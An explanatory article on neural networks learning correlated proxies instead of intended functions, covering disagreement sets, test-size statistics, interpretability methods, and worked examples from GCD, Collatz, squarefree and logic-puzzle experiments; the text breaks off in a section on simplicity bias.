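# Models that learn a correlated proxy instead of the intended computation

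## What does it mean for a model to learn a proxy for the right answer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure changes the weights in small steps until the network's answers match, without anyone writing down the rule the network should follow. The developers then test the network on examples they held back. A high score shows that the network mostly gives right answers on inputs like those in its training data, but it doesn't show which rule the network uses, because more than one rule may produce those answers.

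*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, and the marks showed in the images. The presence of ink mostly matched the correct diagnosis in those images, but it can't help the network judge lesions that no doctor has marked yet. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a predictor does well on data that resemble its training data without matching the solution its makers intended.

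### The intended function, the proxy and the disagreement set

Let f stand for the intended function, the input-output rule that the network's makers want it to learn. Let h stand for the proxy, a different rule that gives the same answers as f on most or all training inputs. The training distribution, P, assigns each possible input its probability of turning up in the training data. Inputs from P are familiar, or in-distribution; inputs from elsewhere are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution. The disagreement set D contains every input on which the two rules give different answers:

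D = {x : f(x) ≠ h(x)}

For the skin lesions, D is the set of unmarked cancers and marked but harmless spots. A network that computes exactly h is wrong on all of D and right everywhere else, so its error rate on familiar inputs is P(D), the probability that an input from P falls in D. This is a standard way to treat error. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), for example, describes a classifier's expected error as shorthand for its expected disagreement with the function that assigns the true labels.

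The same reasoning applies to any other source of inputs, such as the requests users send after release. If Q is the distribution of those requests, the network's error rate on them is Q(D). *ODD* (2025), a study of how to estimate accuracy without labels, uses the gap between the two error rates, which in this notation is Q(D) − P(D). That gap can be large, because a proxy can be wrong on only one in a million familiar inputs but on half of the unfamiliar ones.

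Both f and h are rules relating inputs to outputs, and neither specifies the steps a network takes to compute the output. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Such a network might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two. Both methods always give the same total, so the disagreement set is empty and neither method is a proxy for the other. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. An odd internal method is evidence of a proxy only if it gives a different answer for some input.

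### Proxies that err rarely and proxies that never err on familiar inputs

The evidence needed to expose a proxy depends on whether P(D), the probability that an input from the training distribution falls in the disagreement set, is zero. If P(D) is small but above zero, the proxy gets a few familiar inputs wrong, and a large enough test will eventually include some of them. If P(D) is zero, the proxy is still wrong on some inputs, but all of them are unfamiliar, so no test from the training distribution can expose it, however large.

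Researchers can create the second situation on purpose by removing every training input on which two rules give different answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with strings of parentheses, so that counting the symbols and checking their nesting give the same answer on every training string. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same design.

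This also happens without anyone planning it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Ordinary test scores hardly changed, but scores on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs, varied from one retrained model to the next.

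That variation between retrained copies helps with diagnosis. The ink marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that the image of the lesion may lack, so the best-scoring predictor had to use them. When the best score requires a proxy, we would expect every retrained copy to rely on it. Differences between copies suggest instead that the training data left the choice of rule open. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the training objective, which measures error only on familiar data and so leaves performance on unfamiliar data undetermined.

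### How much a clean test score shows

Suppose a network computes h, and its makers test it on n independent inputs from P. The chance that the test includes at least one input from D is

1 − (1 − P(D))ⁿ

If f and h differ on 1 input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 items has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of revealing the difference. Otherwise, the wrong rule gets a perfect score. A test needs about 6,900 items for a 50% chance of catching the difference and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The error rate still matters, since a system that handles a million inputs a day would get about a hundred of them wrong.

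The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the error rate when a network makes no mistakes on a test. A network with error rate ε gets all n items right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After zero errors in n trials, 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. Zero errors on 1,000 items therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example.

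| Test items | Chance of showing a difference of 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0% | 1% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |

Many tests in use belong in the top rows of this table or above them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, count 500 items in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, about 300 in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 75 in MLE Bench, a set of data-science competitions. They also warn against the usual error bar, which comes from the formula √(θ(1 − θ)/n) for a measured accuracy θ. When a model gets everything right, θ is 1 and the error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. Benchmark items are also not always independent. Ten questions about the same passage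 provide less information than ten questions about ten passages, so even 3/n is too optimistic for such items.

Medicine has the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, cautions that zero recorded events do not show a drug to be harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. For a neural network, the corresponding question is whether the test could include any inputs from D. When P(D) is zero, the formula gives a detection chance of zero for every n. The 3/n limit is still correct, but it is no longer useful because it applies only to familiar inputs, where the error rate really is zero. A stress test can do better, but its designer must already have some idea of where the two rules differ. That requirement is the main reason to look at the network's internals.

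### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Transformers are the dominant design for language models and the main subject of research on networks' internals. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that model, and each layer adds something to them. For a vector v, leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

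v′ = v + Attention(v), and then v″ = v′ + MLP(v′)

At any depth, the vector is its starting value plus everything the layers up to that point have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the model's components exchange information.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, moving information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens available to it, which sum to one, and writes the weighted mixture of their information into the token's vector. In "The Colosseum is in", a head might move information about "Colosseum" to the last position, where the model has to produce the next word.

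Neurons belong to the other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns every negative value into zero) and contributes the result to the layer's output. Researchers call all these intermediate values activations. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with every input. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so nobody can work out the network's rule simply by examining neurons one at a time.

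### Circuits, probes, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the network predicts C. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. A later head, the induction head, uses these records to find the position just after the earlier B, and copies C from there.

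Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. That may be enough for a general account of how a network does a task, but it is a serious gap when the question is whether the network departs from f on one input in 10,000, because components outside the circuit may determine the network's output on those inputs.

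A probe is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A network that computes a proxy may well carry the information that the intended function would need. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene on it, and probes belong to the first group.

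In an ablation, the experimenter neutralises a component by overwriting its activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, then records how the output changes. For example, ablating the induction head tests whether the network still continues A B C A B with C. A large change indicates that the component mattered. A small change is harder to interpret, because some networks have backup heads that take over when another head fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30%.

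Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network had on another input, which lets the experimenter choose what to vary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with its saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Components that register only that the sentence is in English have the same value in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Interchange interventions are a stricter use of the same operation, in which the experimenter uses an explicit algorithm to predict what each replacement should do to the output.

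Patching in only one direction can also miss part of a mechanism. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the answer depends on two components that must both work. Repairing one of them in a corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, while damaging one in a normal run breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the answer, but damaging one has no effect.

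Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results are evidence only about the prompts used in the experiment. If a proxy is always right on familiar inputs, a patching study that uses only familiar prompts will include none where the proxy gives the wrong answer. Any conclusion about D then depends on the assumption that the model uses the same mechanism there.

### Three verdicts and what each predicts

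Evidence of this sort can support the conclusion that a network performs the intended computation, computes the proxy, or does some of each depending on the input. All three are compatible with a perfect test score, but they lead to different results on the disagreement set D. A network that performs the intended computation answers correctly throughout D, while one that computes the proxy always answers h(x) and so is wrong on every member of D. A network that does some of each gets part of D right, and its error rate there can be anywhere between those two extremes.

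Researchers have found this mixture in trained models. In the three-number addition task, Pîslar and colleagues found that the early layers of GPT-2 small held the numbers separately and that the last layer held only their total. In the layers between, no single account of which numbers the network had already added was accurate for all inputs, and an account that assigned different intermediate sums to different inputs fitted better. Li and colleagues found a sharper split in some of their small transformers, which followed an accurate rule on familiar inputs and a much cruder one on unfamiliar inputs.

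It can also be too easy to conclude that a network has learned a mixture of f and h. On a yes-or-no task, every answer the network gives on D agrees with one of the two rules, so any behaviour on D counts as some mixture of them. The conclusion is informative only if the researcher states in advance which inputs follow which rule. Pîslar and colleagues face the same trade-off in their method. A hypothesis that assigns no internal structure to an input is trivially faithful to the network, while one that explains more inputs has more chances to be wrong.

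A judgement about whether a model has learned a proxy applies to one trained network, not to its design or dataset. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that changing the random seed can produce networks that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms, yet most circuit studies examine a single model. Finding a circuit for the intended computation in one network is therefore weak evidence that a network trained from another seed has it too, even if both have perfect scores.

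## What does a proxy look like when it can be written down exactly?

Arithmetic is convenient for studying proxies because a computer can supply the right answer to any problem and the experimenter can choose the problems. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to compute it and found a short rule that accounts for nearly all of their answers, including the wrong ones.

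### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Each model took two numbers as input and output a third. Charton drew the training numbers uniformly between 1 and a million and generated new pairs throughout training. Since there are 10¹² possible pairs, almost every test pair was new to the model. The model received each number as a sequence of digits in some base B. For example, 160 is the sequence 1, 6, 0 in base 10 and 5, 10 in base 30, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10. Charton first trained models on the same task in twenty bases between 2 and 1,024, changing only how the numbers were written.

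There were two tests. The natural test had 100,000 random pairs from the training distribution. Most such pairs have a small GCD, because the probability that two large random numbers have the GCD k is

P(gcd = k) = 6/(π²k²)

About 61% of random integer pairs have a greatest common divisor (GCD) of 1, and about 6 in 100,000 have a GCD of 97. Charton therefore built a balanced test with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100 and counted how many of the 100 GCDs a model got right.

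The base-10 model scored 84.7% on the natural test but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right on the balanced one. Sorting the answers by the true GCD revealed three rules:

1. The model gave the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that had the same GCD.
2. The answer was right when the GCD was a number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} times a number from {1, 5, 25}. These products contain no primes except 2 and 5, the prime factors of 10.
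3. For any other GCD, the answer was the largest of these products that divides it.

Together the rules define the proxy h. If L is the set of products in the second rule, then

h(a, b) = the largest member of L that divides both a and b

D = {(a, b) : gcd(a, b) is not in L}

Thirteen members of L are no larger than 100 (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100), which explains the score on the balanced test. The formula for D also makes it easy to construct pairs that the model should get wrong:

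| Pair | True GCD | Answer under the rules | Share of random pairs with this GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,003 and 600,003 | 3 | 1 | 6.8% |
| 350,007 and 700,007 | 7 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 150,015 and 300,015 | 15 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 320,032 and 640,032 | 32 | 16 | 0.06% |

The rules are very well supported but not proved. The test has about 1,000 pairs per GCD, so even if the rules hold for every pair tested, the rule of three allows that they could still fail for up to 0.3% of pairs with that GCD. The balanced test also has no pairs with a GCD above 100, but only about 0.6% of random pairs have one that large.

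### Why the last digits reveal some divisors and not others

The numbers in L are those whose divisibility shows in the last few digits. Take any number n and split off its last m digits in base B. Then

n = q × Bᵐ + r

where r is the number formed by those last digits. If d divides Bᵐ, then d divides n exactly when it divides r, and the rest of n doesn't matter. In base 10, 4 divides 100, so two digits are enough to test for 4: 316 is divisible by 4 because 16 is. Testing for 8 takes three digits and testing for 16 takes four.

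The last digits of a number give no information about whether it is divisible by 3, because 3 doesn't divide any power of 10. Both 12 and 112 end in 12, but only 12 is divisible by 3. The schoolbook test adds up all the digits, so changing any one of them can change the result. Divisibility by 7 also depends on all the digits, and its test in base 10 is more complicated.

Charton proposes that the models compare trailing digits. In a prime base such as 2, this means counting the final zeros that two numbers share. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in binary. They share two final zeros, and the base-2 model correctly gives their GCD as 2² = 4. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, which share no final zeros, so the model answers 1 when the GCD is 7.

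The best evidence for this account comes from changing the base. In base 30, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, the model got 27 of the 100 GCDs right, including 3, 9 and 27. In base 31, which is prime, it got only 1 and 31 right. The two models had the same task and nearly the same digit sequences, but very different disagreement sets, as the trailing-digit account predicts. Making the network larger had almost no effect. In base 30, a model with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

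The number of digits a model uses evidently depends on the base, and the divisibility rules alone don't determine it. Charton's remark that in practice the models learn only the tests that need two digits fits base 210, where the model learned to test for 4 but not 8, and base 420, where it learned 16 but not 32. It doesn't fit base 10, where the model recognised 16, which takes four digits.

### Checking the rules against the score

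If the rules are right, they should also predict the score on the natural test. A model that computes h is right whenever the GCD belongs to L, so its accuracy is the sum of 6/(π²k²) over the members of L. Every member is a power of 2 times a power of 5, so the sum splits into two factors:

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625)

= 0.6079 × 1.3320 × 1.0416 ≈ 0.843

The predicted score is 84.3% and the measured score was 84.7%. The small excess isn't surprising, because Charton reports the best of six runs, which favours lucky test samples. One-layer models in the same base scored between 84.2% and 84.4%. The worked example in *Int2Int* (2025), the code Charton released for experiments of this kind, gives 84.6% for base 1,000, which has the same prime factors as base 10.

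The calculation also works for other bases. The table assumes that a model recognises every product of the base's prime factors, which slightly overstates what some models learned.

| Base | Prime factors | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | GCDs right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
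| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

Charton's appendix predicts much higher scores for two of these bases, 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, because it combines the prime factors with the wrong formula. The appendix suggests that a model scores below these predictions when it hasn't learned some of the powers, but adding up the probabilities directly removes the discrepancy. The rules therefore fit the data better than the paper claims.

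The natural score can be very misleading. The base-420 model was right on 96.8% of random pairs but wrong on 62 of the 100 GCDs. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) stopped using accuracy on random pairs for this task because they considered it too optimistic. But neither test is correct in general. The natural score estimates 1 − P(D), which is what matters to someone whose inputs are random pairs. The balanced score estimates 1 − Q(D), where Q is a distribution in which every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally common.

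### The proxy changed during training

The set L grew in sudden steps. The base-30 model at first predicted 17 GCDs correctly. Around epoch 50 (an epoch was 300,000 examples), it learned to recognise 25, along with 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8 around epoch 220 and 27 around epoch 660. The rules held throughout as L grew.

In large bases, models eventually learned primes that don't divide the base. One base-1,000 model got 13 GCDs right after 84 epochs, then its training error stayed flat for about a hundred epochs. It got 0.2% of the pairs with GCD 3 right at epoch 188 and 93% five epochs later. By epoch 220 it got 22 GCDs right, because every product already in L could now also appear multiplied by 3. Charton compares this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new inputs right long after it has fitted its training data. The comparison is loose because these models kept receiving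 new examples and had no fixed training set to memorise.

A description of the proxy is therefore valid for only one stage of training, and the proxy also differed between runs. Two models in base 2,401 learned the primes 2 and 3 in opposite orders. One learned 2 at epoch 39, and the other did not learn it until epoch 399.

Changing the training data had a much larger effect than training for longer. Under uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, so a model almost never trains on an easy case like the GCD of 6 and 9. Charton tried a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit numbers, and left the tests unchanged. In base 10, the natural score rose from 84.7% to 97.6%, and the number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48. The best model, in base 2,401, got 73 right. Its list still lacked the primes from 29 to 97, and it answered 1 for them.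 The improved models followed the same rules with a longer list L.

Charton and Kempe found that repeating training examples can also increase the number of GCDs a model gets right. They trained each model on about a billion examples, with numbers written in base 1,000. Models trained only on new pairs got 27 GCDs right on average, while models trained on the same 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62 right.

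### Where the rules stopped describing the model

Charton also made large GCDs more common in training. With log-uniform numbers and GCD k appearing in proportion to 1/k, the base-1,000 model predicted 91 GCDs correctly, up from 71, while its natural score fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. In base 2, the same change left too few pairs with GCD 1 for the model to learn that case, and its natural score dropped to 16.5%.

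When Charton made all hundred GCDs equally common, the second and third rules failed. In base 10, the natural score fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268, while the number of correct GCDs stayed at 14 or 15. The model was still sorting the pairs by the same trailing-digit tests. It still grouped together nearly all pairs whose GCD had no factor of 2 or 5, such as 1, 3, 7 and 9, but its answer for that group changed from 1 at epoch 266 to a mixture of 11 and 19 at epoch 267, and then to 73 at epoch 268. Under natural training, 1 is the best guess for this group because it is by far the most common GCD in it. With equal frequencies, no guess is better than another, and the answer drifted.

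This behaviour can still be described, since the groups are known even if the answer for each group isn't. In base 1,000 this description failed too. By epoch 400 the model was giving 18 different answers to pairs in the group that contains GCD 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. By epoch 740 it had nevertheless learned 95 of the 100 GCDs. It did worst on GCDs 1, 2 and 3, getting 43%, 74% and 85% of pairs right. Because these GCDs are so common, such a model can be right on at most about 60% of random pairs, according to the formula for P(gcd = k). So although its balanced score was nearly the best, the model did worse on random pairs than one that always answers 1, and no short rule described its mistakes.

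### Collatz steps

The GCD task has few possible answers, and most random pairs share one of them. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same method to a task with millions of different answers. In a Collatz sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. Their task, the long Collatz step, starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7 the sequence is 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13. If the odd rule applies k times and the halving k′ times, the answer is

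κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For n = 7, k is 3 and k′ is 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained a model in every base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million odd numbers below 10¹². Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. They grouped the inputs into residue classes, which contain the numbers that leave the same remainder on division by a power of 2. For a large enough power, each model was right on more than 95% of the numbers in some classes and under 1% in all the others. The base-11 model got almost everything right when the remainder on division by 16 was 1, 9 or 11, and almost nothing otherwise. A model that was right on only those three of the eight possible odd remainders would score 37.5%, and the base-11 model scored 37%.

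The remainders matter because the last binary digits of n determine k and k′. The value of k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, and Charton and Narayanan proved that k′ also depends only on the final digits. Each pair of values occurs for a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′ of all odd numbers. The models learned one pair after another, roughly from the most common to the rarest, and correctly handled almost every input with a learned pair.

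The disagreement set of the base-32 model is nearly as easy to write down as the one for GCDs. The model failed on every test input with k above 9, meaning every input of the form 1,024m − 1. These make up 1 in 512 odd numbers, so a test of 100,000 should contain about 195 of them. The test contained 212, and they accounted for most of the model's 265 errors. The model would probably have made no errors on a random test of 100 items.

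The wrong answers are predictable too. In most odd bases, about 70% of the errors were exactly the right answer times a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8. The models had performed the first part of the calculation correctly and then halved too few times. When k was 1, for example, the base-27 model could handle up to three halvings. The number 53 leads to 80, which needs four halvings to reach 5, so a model that stops after three gives 10. Rules of this kind accounted for over 99% of a model's answers for values of k it had learned, and 85% to 95% for larger values of k.

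Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models don't rely on shortcuts, because the pattern reflects a deep property of Collatz sequences. That reasonably describes how the models reach their answers, but the base-32 model's input-output rule is still a proxy for κ. It agrees with κ on 99.7% of inputs and is wrong on an infinite, easily described set. The base-11 model's rule is wrong on most inputs, so it is more a partial solution than a proxy.

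The data change that helped so much with GCDs did not help with odd bases here. When Charton and Narayanan made large values of k more common in training, most odd-base models scored zero.

Transformers make structured errors even on a single Collatz step, n/2 or 3n + 1. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on sets of 250 to 64,000 numbers and examined the errors of models whose training set was slightly too small. Computing 3n + 1 requires carrying from one digit to the next. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 pass on a carry that depends on the carry they receive, so a run of them lets the last digit of the input affect the first digit of the output. Accuracy on odd inputs fell as these runs grew longer. In base 6 no digit behaves this way, and models needed far fewer training numbers, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted before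 training any of them.

### Squarefree numbers

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 isn't, because 4 divides it. About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so a model that always answers yes is right that often. Lowry-Duda (2025) points out in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* that a standard network given a number n will slowly learn to check whether 4, 9, 25 and so on divide n, and credits the observation to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg.

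That proxy is 96.8% accurate, close to the 96.7% that Lowry-Duda gives. Of all numbers, 64% (3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25) are not divisible by 4, 9 or 25. A model that calls all of these squarefree is wrong only on those with a larger square factor, which make up 3.2% of all numbers. The smallest number it gets wrong is 49. Checking more squares can bring the accuracy as close to 100% as one likes, even though the model still has no general method for finding square factors.

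Lowry-Duda tested what a model would do without this proxy by giving transformers only the remainders of n on division by each of the first hundred primes. These remainders don't directly show whether a small square divides n. The remainder for 2, for example, shows whether n is even, but not whether 4 divides it. The models still reached 70.64% accuracy, about ten points better than always answering yes.

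In further experiments, a model that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1%. The models did not seem to be reconstructing n from its remainders, although this is possible in principle. Models trained to output the remainder on division by 4 did badly, and models that received remainders for the second hundred primes instead of the first did no better than chance.

A model can be right 70.3% of the time about whether a number is squarefree by checking only whether it is even. Only 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81.1% of odd numbers, so answering no for even numbers and yes for odd ones is correct for 59.5% of even numbers and 81.1% of odd ones. Lowry-Duda calculated that using the first 25 primes raises accuracy only to 70.34%.

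But a matching score is weaker evidence than Charton's sorted answers. Lowry-Duda also reports the model's results separately for the squarefree and non-squarefree numbers in a set of 20,000. The even-odd rule would correctly reject 76% of the numbers that aren't squarefree and accept 67% of those that are. The model rejected 59% and accepted 78%, so it evidently used more than whether n was even. Its overall score was still about the same because, for many even numbers, either answer is about equally likely to be right. An even number with no other small prime factor, for instance, has about a 50% chance of being squarefree. "Divisibility by small primes" is a good summary of the information the model used, but nobody has written down its exact rule.

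Lowry-Duda also trained models on the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The models could partly detect the zeros but guessed whether the others were 1 or −1. This is consistent with *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, in which Pozdnyakov (2026) proves that several standard training methods can't learn this function efficiently.

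### What the mathematics contributed

None of the GCD, long Collatz or squarefree studies examined weights or activations. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) describes Charton's approach as designing experiments to test hypotheses and considers it promising for other applications. How widely it can be used depends on what those applications have in common with number theory.

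Number theory's most important contribution was a way to sort the inputs. When the test pairs were sorted by GCD, the base-10 model's answers were almost perfectly regular. If Charton had sorted them by size, the model would have looked about 84% accurate everywhere, with errors scattered at random. Likewise, nothing about a number's base-11 digits suggests grouping it by its remainder on division by 16, and Charton and Narayanan needed a theorem to explain why that grouping worked. Number theory also supplied the frequency of each group, which made it possible to predict a score from a proposed rule. It also provided a way to generate any number of rare cases.

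Even with all this knowledge, it was easy to form the wrong hypothesis. Lowry-Duda recalls that discussions with other mathematicians kept returning to ways of computing the function from the remainders, although the model was only predicting it from correlations. For a task like diagnosing skin lesions, nobody has a formula for how often each kind of image occurs or a theorem about which features to sort by, so someone has to notice the ink before they can study it as a proxy.

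Input-output experiments also don't show how a model computes its answers. The odd-base Collatz models clearly distinguish inputs by their last binary digits, which are hard to read from a number in base 11 or 27. When Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to convert numbers from one base to another, the models rarely succeeded unless one base was a multiple of the other, and conversions from odd bases failed almost completely. The researchers say it remains a mystery how the odd-base Collatz models obtain the binary digits.

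Probing a network's internals doesn't always solve this problem. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained probes to read the input's remainder mod 16 from a base-8 model, and they were 100% accurate. They were equally accurate on an untrained network with random weights, because the last two digits of the input determine that remainder. The same objection would apply to a probe that finds trailing-digit information in Charton's GCD models. Only quantities that combine many digits, such as the first digit of the output (99.5% accuracy against 85%), were easier to read from the trained network than from the random one.

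## Why does training settle on a proxy when the right computation was possible?

A network can learn a proxy even when it is large enough to compute the intended function. Statistics in its training data may predict most of the answers, gradient descent may be unable to find the intended function, or the network may have too few layers to work through a long calculation one step at a time. These causes can occur together, but researchers have studied each in tasks where the right answer is known.

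### Statistics that predict the answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the language model BERT on a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic (*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, 2022). Each puzzle gives some facts, some rules and a query. For example, Alice is kind and brave, anyone kind and brave is calm, and anyone calm is happy. Is Alice happy? Forward chaining solves every such puzzle by applying each rule whose conditions hold, adding its conclusion to the facts, and repeating. The puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and take at most six steps.

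BERT can carry out this procedure. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer parsed the text and each later layer performed one round of forward chaining. With 12 layers, this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

They then trained ordinary copies on puzzles generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow from them. The labels-first method decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can generate every puzzle in SimpleLogic and differ only in how often each puzzle appears. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle takes.

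| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

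For the network in the first two rows, the error rate on six-step puzzles rises from 4.5% to 42.7%. Its disagreement set is the same in both tests, but the labels-first method draws from that set more than nine times as often. Training on both kinds of puzzle didn't solve the problem. The resulting network scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly modified labels-first set, in which true statements had more alternative proofs.

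The number of rules in a puzzle predicts its answer. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so queries tend to be true more often when there are more rules, however the puzzles are generated. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts predicts the answer for the same reason. Rules with more conditions apply less often, so they make "true" answers less common. The strength of these correlations depends on how the puzzles were generated, so a network that relies on them loses accuracy when that method changes.

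To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which about half of the answers were "true" for any number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test and 88.3% on the balanced one. They attribute the whole drop to reliance on the number of rules, but the balanced puzzles are probably a little harder, since a network trained on balanced data also scored lower on them (94.4%) than on the original test (97.0%). Balancing the training data also raised accuracy on the labels-first test from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is better evidence that the network had relied on the number of rules. Most of the failure remained, so the number of rules was only one of its causes.

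Balancing the data for every such statistic would be very expensive. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half. Balancing this group means discarding "true" puzzles until only a fraction 2(1 − p) of the group is left. To end up with as many puzzles as before, one has to generate

k = 1/(2(1 − p))

times as many. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are "true", which makes k about 5.5. Restricting the average number of conditions per rule to a narrow range raises the share to 97.5% and k to 20. Puzzles that also have exactly 58 rules are "true" 99.1% of the time, and k is 55.6.

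Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such statistics is infeasible, because the combinations are countless and some may be too complex for a person to think of. This argument rests on practical difficulty and doesn't prove that removal is impossible. A more basic obstacle is that the correct answer is itself a feature of the puzzle and predicts the label perfectly. A designer must therefore remove only the wrong features, which requires knowing what they are.

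### How much data it takes to abandon a proxy

The statistics explain why a proxy is available, but not why training stops there when the exact rule would eliminate the remaining errors. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it were choosing the shortest description of its training data. The description includes the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For a rule r and N training examples, its length in bits is

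cost(r) = L(r) + N × E(r)

where L(r) is the length of the rule and E(r) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions require. A short but inaccurate proxy h has the lower cost when N is small. The intended function f becomes cheaper when N exceeds

N* = (L(f) − L(h)) / (E(h) − E(f))

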